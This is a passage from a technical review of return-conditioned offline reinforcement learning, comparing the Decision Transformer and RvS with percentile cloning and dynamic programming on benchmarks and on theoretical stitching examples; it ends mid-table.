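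These results assume a single objective. When one model serves several tasks, repeated rounds can make it worse. Eysenbach and colleagues break each round into two steps. The first pools the data that the model collected while pursuing different tasks, which in effect averages its policies for those tasks. The second re-weights the average in favour of one task, using the formula above. Re-weighting improves on the average, but pooling can lower performance by more than re-weighting raises it. In their example, with one decision and two tasks that call for different actions, a single round leaves the policies about 13 percent worse than before. They also prove that in some problems every further round lowers performance.

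The pooling does no harm if the tasks never lead through the same states, and it can help if they call for similar actions. The 13 percent loss does not contradict Russo's proof, because Russo compares the new policy with the pooled policy that produced the data, while the loss is relative to a policy that already knew which task it was pursuing.

### What limited data cost

A real network has a finite log, and its loss stays somewhat above the minimum. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the resulting loss of return, relative to the perfect learner, by

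(C/α) × H² × √(2L)

Here L is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's action probabilities and the perfect learner's. C limits how much more often the perfect learner visits any state than the behaviour policy does. The coverage α now has to hold at every state, not only at the start. α appears in the denominator because L averages over all the returns in the data. If only one visit in a thousand leads to the target return, a network can be badly wrong about that return and still have a low average loss.

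With N trajectories, the part of the bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving that part takes 16 times as many trajectories. The true rate may be better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a similar bound for percentile cloning and compare both with an existing bound for dynamic programming. The dynamic programming bound requires the data to cover the states and actions that the best policy uses, but it does not require return coverage. However, its assumptions about which value estimates the network can represent are less intuitive.

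Russo derives a related bound for tasks that end in success or failure. Its mismatch term instead compares how often the recorded successes visit a state with how often a policy that imitates them does. These frequencies can differ because the recorded successes also benefited from lucky transitions, which imitating the actions does not reproduce. In a deterministic environment the two are equal, so a low loss on the recorded successes guarantees a success rate close to the perfect learner's.

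Even then, coverage can make the amount of data required impossibly large. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem that amounts to a choice between two rooms. In the better room, one action gives a reward of 1, and the behaviour policy takes it a tenth of the time. In the other, one action gives a reward of 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. Any other action ends the rewards for the rest of the episode. The best policy enters the better room and receives a reward of 1 at every step.

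Suppose the user asks for a return of k, a whole number below H/2. In the better room, this takes k high-reward actions in a row, which has a probability of about 0.1ᵏ. In the worse room it takes 2k rewarded actions in a row, but the behaviour policy takes each of them half the time, so the probability is about 0.25ᵏ. A return of k is therefore better evidence for the worse room, and asking for it pushes the model towards that room. Only a return above H/2 is evidence for the better room, and its probability is roughly 10 to the power of −H/2, or one in ten billion for an episode of 20 steps. Dynamic programming requires only data on each action's reward and where the action leads, which a few dozen visits to each room would usually provide.

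This argument treats every return separately, and a neural network might do better by generalising from common returns to rare ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point moving on a plane with a goal region in the centre. The behaviour policy was a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and each dataset had 100 trajectories of 400 steps. They varied only the reward. The dense reward was 1 inside the goal region and fell gradually with distance outside it. The sparse reward was 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The "ring of fire" reward added a penalty of −1 in a ring around the goal. The ring has a larger area than the goal region, so a random walk that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than it gained at the goal.

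With the dense reward, both RvS and the Decision Transformer performed well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, an offline method based on dynamic programming. Both did worse with the sparse reward, and neither achieved a positive return with the ring of fire. Trying several target returns did not help. The experiment is small, with three training runs per method, but luck cannot explain the failure because the environment is deterministic. A lack of information about movement does not explain it either, since the same random walk produced the data in all three cases. The networks could generalise across returns when the returns indicated how close a trajectory had come to the goal, but failed when hardly any trajectory that reached the goal had a good return.

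## Does it do better than copying the best trajectories?

In a deterministic environment, a perfect return-conditioned learner replays the recorded trajectories that achieved its target return. Percentile cloning gets almost the same behaviour more simply, by imitating only the best trajectories. *Decision Transformer* introduced percentile cloning to check whether the return-conditioned model did anything more.

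Cloning the top 10 percent means training a network to imitate only the best episodes, which are added until they make up 10 percent of the recorded time steps. The network is given neither returns nor poor trajectories, so it cannot learn how poor trajectories differ from good ones. This makes it a fair control for the claim that a return-conditioned model learns structure. Both methods use supervised learning to imitate recorded actions, and both use returns, but cloning the top 10 percent uses them only to choose the training episodes. Plain behaviour cloning is too weak a control when the data mix good and poor trajectories, because a model that only imitates the good ones will beat it.

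Copying the best trajectories requires choosing what percentage to keep, and a return-conditioned model requires choosing a target return. Chen and colleagues argue that a sensible return is easier to guess than the best percentage. Researchers often tune both in the simulator, which someone with only offline data could not do.

### What selection costs

Keeping a fraction ρ of N trajectories leaves ρN to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove an error bound in which one part shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so keeping a tenth of them makes that part about 1.8 times as large. If good returns are very rare, ρ has to be tiny and the increase is much larger.

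A return-conditioned model keeps all N trajectories, but it has to fit a richer function, with a different policy for every return. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of policies the network can represent, divided by the number of trajectories. If handling every return makes this logarithm ten times as large, that cancels the benefit of having ten times the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to do better when the poor trajectories still contain useful information about how to interact with the environment, which has to be tested empirically.

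### The 2021 comparison on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets. Six came from D4RL's walking robots, and they generated the other two themselves using a simulated arm called Reacher. A score of 100 matches an expert and 0 matches random actions. The "medium" datasets record a single policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" datasets record everything an agent did while training up to that level, so the quality of the behaviour in them varies widely. The table gives the average score on each kind.

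| Data | Decision Transformer | Cloning the top 10% | Cloning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four medium datasets | 58.9 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| Four medium-replay datasets | 51.0 | 53.7 | 18.6 |

Selecting the best trajectories makes little difference when all of them are about equally good. On the mixed data, the Decision Transformer scores almost three times as high as plain cloning, but so does percentile cloning, which copies only the best trajectories. Selection is therefore enough to explain the improvement.

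The paper gives overall averages of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for percentile cloning, but the Decision Transformer's eight listed scores average 54.9. Most of the difference comes from one Reacher dataset, where the Decision Transformer scored 18.0 and percentile cloning scored 33.1. On the six D4RL datasets, the averages are 61.7 and 61.6. The Decision Transformer did best on the replay data of Hopper, a one-legged robot, with 82.7 ± 7.0 against 70.6, but it scored lower than cloning on the replay data of the other two walking robots. Each of its scores averages three training runs, and the table gives no error bars for cloning, so differences of a few points mean little.

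### The 2021 comparison on Atari

The Atari results look much better for the Decision Transformer. The dataset was 500,000 steps, or 1 percent of the games that a Q-learning agent recorded during training. The scores below are means and standard deviations over three runs, scaled so that a professional player gets 100.

| Method | Breakout | Qbert | Pong | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 15.1 ± 11.4 | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 2.4 ± 0.7 |
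| Cloning the top 10% | 28.5 ± 8.2 | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Cloning the top 40% | 108.2 ± 67.5 | 11.8 ± 5.8 | 72.7 ± 13.3 | 1.6 ± 0.4 |
| Cloning everything | 138.9 ± 61.7 | 17.3 ± 14.7 | 85.2 ± 20.0 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that when data are scarce, the Decision Transformer can use all the trajectories to generalise better, even those with returns far from its target. Data were certainly scarce for these four games. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that five times as much data raised the model's average score on them by a factor of 2.5.

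The table also shows that training on low-scoring play helps, since cloning all the data beat cloning the top 10 percent in every game. But cloning all the data does not use returns, so this improvement does not depend on them. The low-scoring play may only have helped the network learn to process the screen images.

The gap between the Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning on all the data measures what conditioning on the return adds, because Chen and colleagues used the same architecture and hyperparameters for both. On Breakout the gap is 129 points, a little under two standard errors with three runs each, and on Qbert cloning scores slightly higher. These results suggest an advantage but don't establish one. Even if the advantage is real, the model may have learned visual features from all the games and then imitated the good ones. That would use the data better than percentile cloning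 does, but the model would still be selecting good games to copy.

### Removing the poor trajectories

A more direct test is to train the return-conditioned model without the poor trajectories. Bhargava and colleagues sorted D4RL trajectories by return and trained models on the best few percent, then on larger and larger shares of the dataset. The Decision Transformer reached its highest score with about the top 20 percent, and adding poorer trajectories did not make it worse. Cloning peaked at 20 to 40 percent and then deteriorated. The return input thus protected the model from poor trajectories, but there is little sign that the model learned anything useful from them.

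Omori, Dong and Ross ran a similar test in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, with five training runs per method. On nine D4RL datasets, training the Decision Transformer on only the top 10 percent of trajectories lowered its average score from 75.4 to 72.9. They took this to suggest that it can learn from poor trajectories as well as good ones. However, the scores varied by more than this between runs, and the smaller dataset could itself explain a drop. On two robot-arm tasks from Robomimic, another standard collection, training on only the successful trajectories, less than a fifth of the total, raised the success rate from 86 to 91 percent.

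The strongest evidence for return conditioning comes from very small datasets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested six methods on a simulated hand manipulating a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations. RvS and the Decision Transformer beat both plain and percentile cloning. This fits the paper's theory, because the demonstrations were good but not optimal, the rewards were frequent, and percentile cloning on the top tenth would have only two or three demonstrations to train on.

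Percentile cloning can be a poor control on such small datasets. One of D4RL's kitchen datasets contains a small number of human demonstrations, all of which complete the whole task. Emmons and colleagues report a score of 65.0 for cloning all of them and 4.0 for cloning the top tenth. RvS conditioned on rewards scored 1.5, less than either. A return-conditioned model should have to beat whichever form of cloning scores higher.

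### Tasks that end in success or failure

If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, return conditioning and cloning the successful trajectories have the same ideal solution. Every state in a successful trajectory has a return-to-go of 1, and every state in a failed one has 0. A perfect return-conditioned model with a target of 1 therefore takes each action as often as the successful trajectories did, as does a perfect clone of them. Any difference in the two methods' scores must come from how well the networks fit the data or from the transformer's access to earlier steps.

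In AntMaze, cloning only the successful trajectories worked much better than conditioning on return. Emmons and colleagues found that cloning scored 41.4 on average over six datasets, compared with 19.8 for the Decision Transformer and 25.6 for RvS with rewards. On the four datasets from the larger mazes, cloning scored between 28 and 42, and the Decision Transformer never scored above 1. The comparison favours cloning somewhat, because they tuned their cloning networks thoroughly but ran the Decision Transformer with its default settings. Still, the return was enough to identify the successes, and the Decision Transformer largely failed to use it.

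RvS did much better with a goal location as input, averaging 53.5. Emmons and colleagues speculate that the spatial information helped the network generalise, though overlap between the training and test start–goal pairs may also have helped.

Bhargava and colleagues recommended the Decision Transformer for sparse rewards. They took D4RL's walking tasks and moved all of each trajectory's reward to its last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged. Conservative Q-learning's score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, probably because it had to pass value estimates back over many more steps. The Decision Transformer's score fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. Plain cloning scored 38.7.

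Omori and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2025 and added the missing control. Percentile cloning averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. On the Robomimic tasks, cloning only the successful trajectories worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the Decision Transformer. The cloning network had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time. Both methods cope well with sparse rewards, even though cloning is much simpler and can only select which trajectories to copy.

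The return is even less informative in human demonstrations. On Robomimic data from a skilled operator, Bhargava and colleagues report success rates of 91 percent for plain cloning and 83 percent for the Decision Transformer, and cloning also did better on all seven datasets from operators of mixed skill. They suspect that these datasets were too small for a transformer. The reward at the end was also fixed, so a quick demonstration and a clumsy one had the same return.

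### Transformers and plain networks

RvS, a plain network that receives no history, scores only slightly lower than the Decision Transformer, which suggests that the transformer's use of history isn't the source of some deeper understanding. On D4RL's nine walking datasets other than the random ones, the averages calculated from Emmons and colleagues' scores are 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 74.0 for percentile cloning and 71.7 for RvS. The RvS network has 1,024 units in each layer, making it larger than the networks usually used for imitation. This makes sense because it has to represent the policies for poor returns as well as good ones.

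Emmons and colleagues also varied the target on one dataset that combines the trajectories of a medium and an expert walking policy. A target of 100 produced a score of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The scores matched those of the two recorded policies, and none fell in between. They conclude that RvS appears to be "mimicking a subset of the demonstrations". This is unusually direct evidence that the model selects which recorded behaviour to imitate, though it comes from one task and one kind of network.

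### Comparison with dynamic programming

A tie with percentile cloning could also mean that the data contain nothing better to learn. Dynamic programming can help test this, because it can use information that is lost by selecting only the best trajectories.

On the nine walking datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, and conservative Q-learning averaged 80.6 when Emmons and colleagues reran it on a corrected version of the data. The 2021 comparison by Chen and colleagues had favoured the Decision Transformer because it gave conservative Q-learning an average of 63.9, a figure copied from an earlier paper that used an older version of the data. On Atari, the two methods were close in Pong and Seaquest, the Decision Transformer was ahead in Breakout, and conservative Q-learning was far ahead in Qbert, with 104.2 against 15.1.

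Brandfonbrener and colleagues found in 2022 that two other methods based on dynamic programming, implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC, did better than cloning or return conditioning on most D4RL datasets. TD3+BC adds a cloning term to a value-based method. The difference was largest in AntMaze. Dynamic programming also did better on the replay data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. On the pen task, TD3+BC was unstable with 25 demonstrations, but dynamic programming recovered with 5,000 expert trajectories. So on at least some of these tasks, the data supported better policies than selection produced.

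Dynamic programming can be hard to get working. Emmons and colleagues averaged only 11.4 in AntMaze with conservative Q-learning, although its published average, on the older data, was 50.6. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) shows that algorithms can rank very differently on different subsets of a benchmark, even when the subsets are as large as the standard suites. It also notes that the original Decision Transformer results covered a fairly small part of D4RL.

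### Learning from random behaviour

A model that learns to act well from random data might seem to have done more than imitate. In *A Sequence Modelling Approach to Question Answering in Text-Based Games*, Furman, Toledo and colleagues (2022) trained a Decision Transformer entirely on random play. In these games, an agent explores a set of rooms by typing commands such as "open black oven", then answers a question such as where the copper key is. The agent that generated the training data chose at random among the valid commands at each step, typically about eight.

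Furman and colleagues tested the trained model on 500 new games for each type of question and map. In four of the six settings, it gathered more of the information needed to answer than three agents based on Q-learning did. Those agents had each trained on more than 200,000 games, while most of the random datasets had about 40,000. They credit the architecture with an "ability to find structure in inherently noisy data".

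Selection could explain much of this. The random trajectories had an average return of 0.5 to 0.6, but the best ones reached about 4. Part of the reward was a bonus for entering new states, so the trajectories with high returns included those that happened to explore a lot. A network that clones them would learn to keep exploring. The researchers chose the target return by trying several values on separate validation games, and it affected the results on some questions. Raising the target from 1 to 5 raised the information score from 0.20 to 0.31 for questions about whether an object exists on one kind of map.

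The test games were new, so the model must have learned something general about the commands and descriptions. But a clone trained only on the highest-return episodes would have to learn that too, and the study has no cloning baseline. It therefore cannot show that the model learned more from the returns than which episodes to imitate.

Hardly any trajectory gets far in D4RL's random data for walking robots. On this data, Emmons and colleagues report average scores of 3.9 for the Decision Transformer, 2.6 for percentile cloning and 10.1 for conservative Q-learning. Return conditioning gained little over cloning when there were almost no good trajectories to select.

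Random behaviour can be good training data for reaching goals even if it is poor data for earning high returns, because a random trajectory is still a correct example of how to reach the place where it ended. On five goal-reaching tasks, RvS learned from random data and reached its goals 62 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than an earlier method that collected its own data.

### Stronger cloning and noisier data

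A model can also beat plain cloning because the cloning network is too simple. Many cloning networks output a single bell-shaped distribution over actions. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the network may steer between the two paths and into the obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning with networks that can represent several distinct choices scores about as well on D4RL as many offline reinforcement learning methods. Comparisons with older cloning baselines may therefore exaggerate the benefit of conditioning on return.

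A pricing experiment in Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares the methods on a problem whose optimal policy is known. A shop has 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock, setting one of ten prices in each period while demand switches between four levels. Each method learned from 500 recorded episodes, and the experiment was repeated 20 times. RvS earned 97.0 percent of the optimal return, plain cloning 96.8 percent, the Decision Transformer 96.3 percent and conservative Q-learning 92.6 percent. (The survey's text ranks the Decision Transformer above cloning, but its table ranks it slightly below.) The recorded prices were already close to optimal, so there was little room to improve on them. In an earlier version, the recorded policy chose the same price most of the time, and cloning, RvS and the Decision Transformer all learned to charge that price in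 every state.

Rawat then replaced 90 percent of the recorded policy's choices with random prices. Plain cloning still earned at least 95 percent of the optimum, because it picks the most common price in each state, and that price still reflected the original policy. RvS and the Decision Transformer fell to 86 percent. Rawat attributes the drop to having too little data to guide a model given a high target. Random demand may also have contributed, because some high returns would have followed poor prices.

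## Why is combining pieces of different trajectories hard for it?

A model that perfectly copies the best recorded trajectories does no better than they did. To do better, it has to join parts of different trajectories, which is known as stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the Decision Transformer's central limitation. The best early evidence that the Decision Transformer can stitch comes from the paper that introduced the model.

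### The shortest-path experiment

In the shortest-path experiment of *Decision Transformer*, the model learned from random walks on a graph with one-way links and then found nearly optimal paths to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent arrives, so a return of −3 means a path of three steps. Although 15.8 percent of the model's paths were new, that figure means little on its own, because a fresh random walk would often be new too. The paper does not report the lengths of the new paths separately, but the close match to the optimum suggests that most of them were short.

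The model generated its own targets by predicting how likely each return-to-go was from the present node. Chen and colleagues multiplied each probability by a weight that favoured short paths, proportional to 11 − k for a path of k steps. Suppose the network gives a 10 percent chance of reaching the goal in three steps and a 20 percent chance of reaching it in eight. The weights are 8 and 3, so the products are 0.8 and 0.6, and the model selects three steps as its target more often than eight. It never selects a length that has a predicted probability of zero.

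The model drew a new target like this at every node. It could start on a five-step route, reach a node after one step from which another walk had got to the goal in two, and then aim for two. The usual method, which subtracts each reward from the first target, would have left the target at four. The paper's other experiments used the usual method, so the graph result is little evidence of whether those models could combine pieces of different trajectories.

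### A best path in two halves

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a small example in which the usual targets fail even with unlimited data. It has three states, and each episode lasts two steps. The test starts at state s₀, where action a₁ leads to s₂ and action a₀ leads elsewhere, both without reward. At s₂, a₁ earns a reward of 1 and a₀ earns nothing. The best path is therefore to take a₁ twice, for a return of 1.

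Two processes produced the data. One starts at s₀, picks its first action at random, and always takes a₀ if it reaches s₂. The other never visits s₀, but it passes through s₂ and takes a₁ there. Both halves of the best path are thus in the data, but every episode from s₀ has a return of 0. (The published text writes s₁ for s₀ in two places, but the argument is consistent with the labels used here.)

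The table shows what a perfect learner does if it sees only the present state and the target.

| Target at s₀ | Target at s₂ | Choice at s₀ | Choice at s₂ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | undefined | a₁ | undefined |
| 0 | 0 | a₁ half the time | a₀ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a₁ half the time | a₁ | one half |

The data never pair s₀ with a return of 1, so they do not determine what the model does there when given a target of 1. A target of 0 does appear with s₀ in the data, but it does not favour either action. The first step earns no reward, so subtracting the reward leaves the target at 0. The model then takes a₀ at s₂ and fails every time. Liu and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the rule that the target falls only by the rewards received.

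If the target is raised to 1 at s₂, the model succeeds whenever it gets there. Every episode in the data with a return of 1 at s₂ takes a₁ there. Those episodes reached s₂ from somewhere else, but a model without memory does not receive that information, so it takes a₁ too. But no choice of targets that occur in the data raises the success rate above one half, because none of them makes the model more likely to go to s₂.

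In the delivery log, changing the target partway through works, but only if the user already knows that the hall is worth 8, which the model was supposed to infer. A target of 4 at the dock sends the robot to the hall, and a new target of 8 there sends it straight to the desk, for a return of 7. Without knowing the hall's value, the user would have no reason to ask for 4 at the dock, because the log also contains a 6 there. Asking for the best recorded return at each location would send the robot to the lift. Several later methods choose a new target at each step, and they differ in how they deal with this problem.

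### How history gets in the way

The Decision Transformer also sees earlier states and actions, and in the three-state example this removes even the partial success. When the model reaches s₂ from s₀, its input includes s₀, and every recorded episode with that history continued with a₀. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore give a₁ a probability of zero, even if the user raises the target return to 1. Strictly, the data leave this probability undefined, because that history never occurs with a return of 1. But the behaviour policy never took a₁ after that history, and re-weighting cannot raise a probability of zero.

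The hall in the delivery log shows what this means for a real network. The log has two training examples there:

| Came from | Return-to-go | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| dock | 5 | go to store |
| garage | 8 | go to desk |

The origin and the return-to-go each predict the action perfectly. If the robot arrives from the dock with a target of 8, a network that relies on the return-to-go sends it to the desk, while one that relies on the origin sends it to the store. Both networks have the same training loss. A model without memory can only use the return-to-go, so it doesn't face this ambiguity.

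History can reveal which behaviour policy is acting, which makes the recorded action easier to predict. But this makes stitching harder, because the model must continue as a different policy would. In a simulated navigation task, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the memoryless RvS joined two kinds of path that the Decision Transformer did not.

History is harmful only if it predicts something that the present state does not. If a single memoryless policy produced all the data, its next action depends only on the present state, so knowing where the trajectory started does not help a well-trained network predict that action.

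### Can a network generalise to the missing target?

A perfect learner's behaviour is undefined for a return of 1 at s₀, but a neural network always outputs something. Brandfonbrener and colleagues accept that a network might extrapolate successfully, though they report that it did not in their controlled experiments.

In the three-state example, a network could easily succeed by accident. At s₂, high returns go with a₁ and low returns with a₀. If the network applies the same pattern at s₀, a target of 1 makes it choose a₁, which happens to lead to s₂. If someone swapped the names of the two actions at s₀, the world would be essentially the same, but the network would choose the wrong action.

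*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tries to capture generalisation in a theorem. Its example is a two-step game in which the player goes left or right at each step. Going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. The data contain two episodes, right–left and left–right. Each returns 1, and together they include both actions at each step. The best possible return is 2, from going left twice, but the data contain no such episode.

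To prove the theorem, Zhou and colleagues assume that the model's output for an unseen input is a weighted average of its outputs for recorded inputs that end in the same state. At the start of the game, the only such input is a return-to-go of 1, followed equally often by left and right. Given a target of 2, the model therefore goes right half the time. Going right limits the return to 1, so the average return cannot exceed 1.5, whatever happens at the second step. The result covers Decision Transformers with any length of history.

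However, the assumption rules out extrapolation, because an average always lies between the recorded outputs. It also prevents the model from applying what it learned at one state to another. A very simple model that can extrapolate and share what it learns across states can win the game. Its score for going left is a constant for each step plus k times the target, and a score of zero means an even chance of going left.

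- At the second step, a return of 1 goes with left and a return of 0 with right, so training makes k large and positive.
- At the first step, a return of 1 goes equally with both, so the constant settles at −k and the score is −k + k = 0.
- Given a target of 2 at the first step, the score is −k + 2k = k, and the model goes left.

The target then drops to 1, the model goes left again, and it gets the full return of 2. Zhou and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that the states of a typical discrete problem are unrelated to each other. That is reasonable for arbitrary labels, but less so for robot positions or video game frames, where similar states often require similar actions.

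### The same examples from a different game

The simple model performs better partly by luck. Another theorem by Zhou and colleagues relies on the fact that different rewards can produce exactly the same training examples. The table shows the shortest version of their construction, with arrows linking each return-to-go to the recorded action.

| | Left always pays | Right pays first, then left |
|---|---|---|
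| Recorded episodes | right–left and left–right | left–left and right–right |
| Examples at the first step | 1 → left, 1 → right | 1 → left, 1 → right |
| Examples at the second step | 1 → left, 0 → right | 1 → left, 0 → right |
| Best play | left, left | right, left |

A memoryless model trained on either game receives the same examples, so it learns the same policy. The simple model above would go left first in both games, and in the second it would get a return of 1 instead of 2. Treating unseen targets differently would not solve the problem. If a model goes left first with probability p, its average return is at least 1 − p below the best possible in one game and at least p below it in the other, so in one of them the shortfall is at least one half.

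The examples do not include the reward for each step. A return-to-go of 1 does not show whether the player earns that 1 now or later. A transformer given the history can recover the reward by subtracting one return-to-go from the one before it, so this theorem does not apply to that model. But its loss only measures how well it predicts the recorded actions, and it can predict them well without computing the reward for each move.

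### What training does to a missing link

The theorems above concern what the data do not determine. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *ALPINE* that training can also push a network away from a link that is implied by the data but does not appear in them. They trained transformers to find paths on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Each training sequence gives a start and a goal, then lists a path between them. This setting resembles the 2021 experiment, but with a specified goal instead of a return.

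The paper proves that a single-layer transformer could solve this task almost perfectly if someone set its weights by hand, so a lack of capacity is not the main obstacle. It then analyses how a simplified version of the model learns. This version scores each possible next node by adding two weights, one for the pair of present node and next node, and one for the pair of goal and next node. Training turns the first kind of weight into a map of the recorded links, and the second into a record of which nodes have appeared on the way to which goals.

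Each training example raises the score of the node that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. If a node leads to a goal only by a route that combines two recorded paths, it never appears on a recorded path to that goal, so every example with that goal lowers its weight and none raises it. Training therefore lowers the weight of an unrecorded connection just as it lowers the weight of one that does not exist. Wang and colleagues inspected trained one-layer transformers and found that the average weights for the two kinds of connection were almost the same.

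In the tests, accuracy was usually much lower when neither the start nor any node directly after it had appeared on a recorded path to the goal. Six-layer transformers had the same difficulty.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) confirms the problem and traces it to supervised training, which has no mechanism for inferring that if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a network learns such connections more easily when it has to predict several tokens ahead and its architecture is modified. The analogy with return-conditioned models is inexact because the goals in these experiments are arbitrary names, whereas returns are numbers. A network may therefore be able to apply what it learns about one return to a similar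 one.

### How dynamic programming joins the pieces

Dynamic programming solves all of these examples because it learns from single steps. In the three-state example, s₂ is worth 1, since the better action there earns 1. At s₀, a₁ earns nothing and leads to s₂, so a₁ is worth 0 + 1 = 1, while a₀ is worth 0. One process recorded the move to s₂ and another recorded the move that earned the reward, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

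It can also distinguish the two games. The second step is worth 1 in both. When left always earns the reward, going left first is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and going right first is worth 0 + 1 = 1. When right earns the reward on the first step, these values are reversed. The calculation uses each reward directly, whereas the memoryless model receives only sums of rewards.

Pieces of different trajectories can form the best path only if the trajectories together contain every move on that path. What happens after a state must also not depend on how the agent reached it.

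Dynamic programming with a neural network also requires the network to represent the intermediate estimates, as well as the final values. Zhou and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the final values are simple but the rewards are jagged. If Q-learning starts with estimates of zero, its first update makes them equal to the rewards. A two-layer network therefore needs hidden units in proportion to the number of states, while 16 units are enough for a return-conditioned policy.

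In simulations, the return-conditioned network reached the best possible return with 16 units, while Q-learning never did better than a policy that always takes the same action, even with much larger networks. In a second test, a simulated maze, the return-conditioned network averaged between 90 and 113, depending on its size, while conservative Q-learning averaged between 12 and 38. But the data in both tests included the best path, so the return-conditioned network didn't need to combine pieces of different trajectories.

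### Why the graph was easier

The 2021 experiment differs from the counterexamples in almost every respect that matters.

| | Shortest-path experiment | Three-state example | Game where left always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | one random policy | two processes that act differently at s₂ | two fixed sequences of moves |
| Does history help predict the next action? | no | yes | yes |
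| Do the data contain the best return from the start? | probably, in most cases | no | no |
| Target | a new one at each node | the initial target minus rewards | the initial target minus rewards |

Most of the shortest paths through the graph were probably in the data already. Chen and colleagues give the graph a sparsity of 0.1. If this means that a tenth of the possible links between the 20 nodes exist, there are about 38 links, or two from each node. The 1,000 walks of ten steps contain about 10,000 moves, or 500 from each node if they spread evenly. A random walk follows a particular three-step route one time in eight, so that route would occur about 50 times in the data, and a particular six-step route about four times. This rough estimate fits the finding that 84 percent of the generated paths were parts of recorded walks.

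The next step in a random walk does not depend on how the walk reached its current node, so a network can predict it well without treating two walks differently once they reach the same node. Together with a new target at each node, this allows the model to switch from one recorded walk to a shorter one. Chen and colleagues did not report results on the graph with ordinary targets, so it is unclear how many of the new paths the model would have found without a new target at each node.

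## How well does it combine pieces in tests built for that?

The shortest-path experiment used unusual targets on easy data, so it cannot show how well a return-conditioned model normally combines recorded paths. Researchers have since built datasets on which a model should succeed only by combining such paths.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose one robot delivers parcels only in the east wing of an office building and another only in the west wing, and both use the lobby. Their log contains routes from every eastern office to the lobby and from the lobby to every western office, but no trajectory from one wing to the other. A researcher can train a model on this log and then test whether it can carry a parcel from an eastern office to a western one.

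The shared area has to be small, because if the robots often strayed into each other's wings, some trajectories would cover the whole route and the model could copy them. The researcher should also check the log for trajectories that connect the test pairs, since some may exist even in a dataset designed to keep those places apart.

The robots also need to travel in all directions. If the eastern robot always headed for the lobby, a network could learn to go west from every eastern office, ignore the goal, and still deliver the parcel. Random starts and destinations prevent this because the right move from each place then depends on the goal.

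A model may also fail the test because the log is too small or the robot is hard to control, rather than because it can't stitch. To check for this, a method known to stitch should succeed on the same log, and the model under test should be able to complete trips within one wing.

### Stitch-easy and stitch-hard

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two datasets of this kind in 2022. They reused the simulated point and the sparse reward from their experiment with three reward functions and added a wall that limits the routes to the goal.

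In "stitch-easy", some trajectories go up from the start, and others go from the left side to the goal. The best route goes up and then joins the path from the left. RvS did better than percentile cloning and almost as well as the methods based on dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed completely at all six target returns tried, which ranged from 0 to 300.

RvS needed its target for only the second half of this route. Every recorded move at the start goes up, so the network goes up there whatever the target. Once the point meets the path from the left, a high target makes the network move towards the goal. RvS therefore learned how to leave the start from trajectories that earned nothing. The Decision Transformer also receives the preceding steps, which show that the point came from the start, and every recorded trajectory with that history kept going up. Percentile cloning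 probably did worse than RvS because the trajectories with the highest returns all began on the left, so it had no examples of how to leave the start.

"Stitch-hard" adds trajectories that go right from the start, making that the most common first move. The first move now depends on the target, as it does at the dock in the delivery log. RvS failed here and did no better than percentile cloning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that RvS's success on stitch-easy came from defaulting to the recorded behaviour rather than using the target.

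TD3+BC, one of the two methods based on dynamic programming, also did poorly on stitch-hard, which weakens the comparison. The researchers suspect that TD3+BC's training was unstable and that its cloning term biased it towards the common move. The experiment also used only three training runs per method.

### Why D4RL's mazes don't settle the question

Fu and colleagues designed D4RL's AntMaze tasks to test stitching, but in 2024 Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs tested in D4RL's mazes already occur in the training data. The recorded trips start in one region and head towards one of several goal regions, and the test uses similar starts and goals. The direction of travel also depends mostly on location. For example, the recorded policy always goes right in the top corridor of the smallest maze. A model can therefore succeed without connecting places that never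 appear together in a training trip.

Complete routes can still be rare. *Evaluating Stitching Capabilities of RvS Transformer Algorithms*, by Chen, Suresh and Varshney, reproduces an analysis that found that fewer than 5 percent of trajectories in one large-maze dataset pass through every region on the way to the goal. The task therefore mostly tests the ability to find a rare good path, which is different from the ability to connect states that never share a trajectory.

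Chen, Suresh and Varshney tested the Decision Transformer and four of its successors on six AntMaze datasets. They note that several papers claim improved stitching but report results only for the smallest maze, where the original Decision Transformer already does well. The averages below come from their results and show the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

| Model | Main change | Two datasets, smallest maze | Four datasets, larger mazes |
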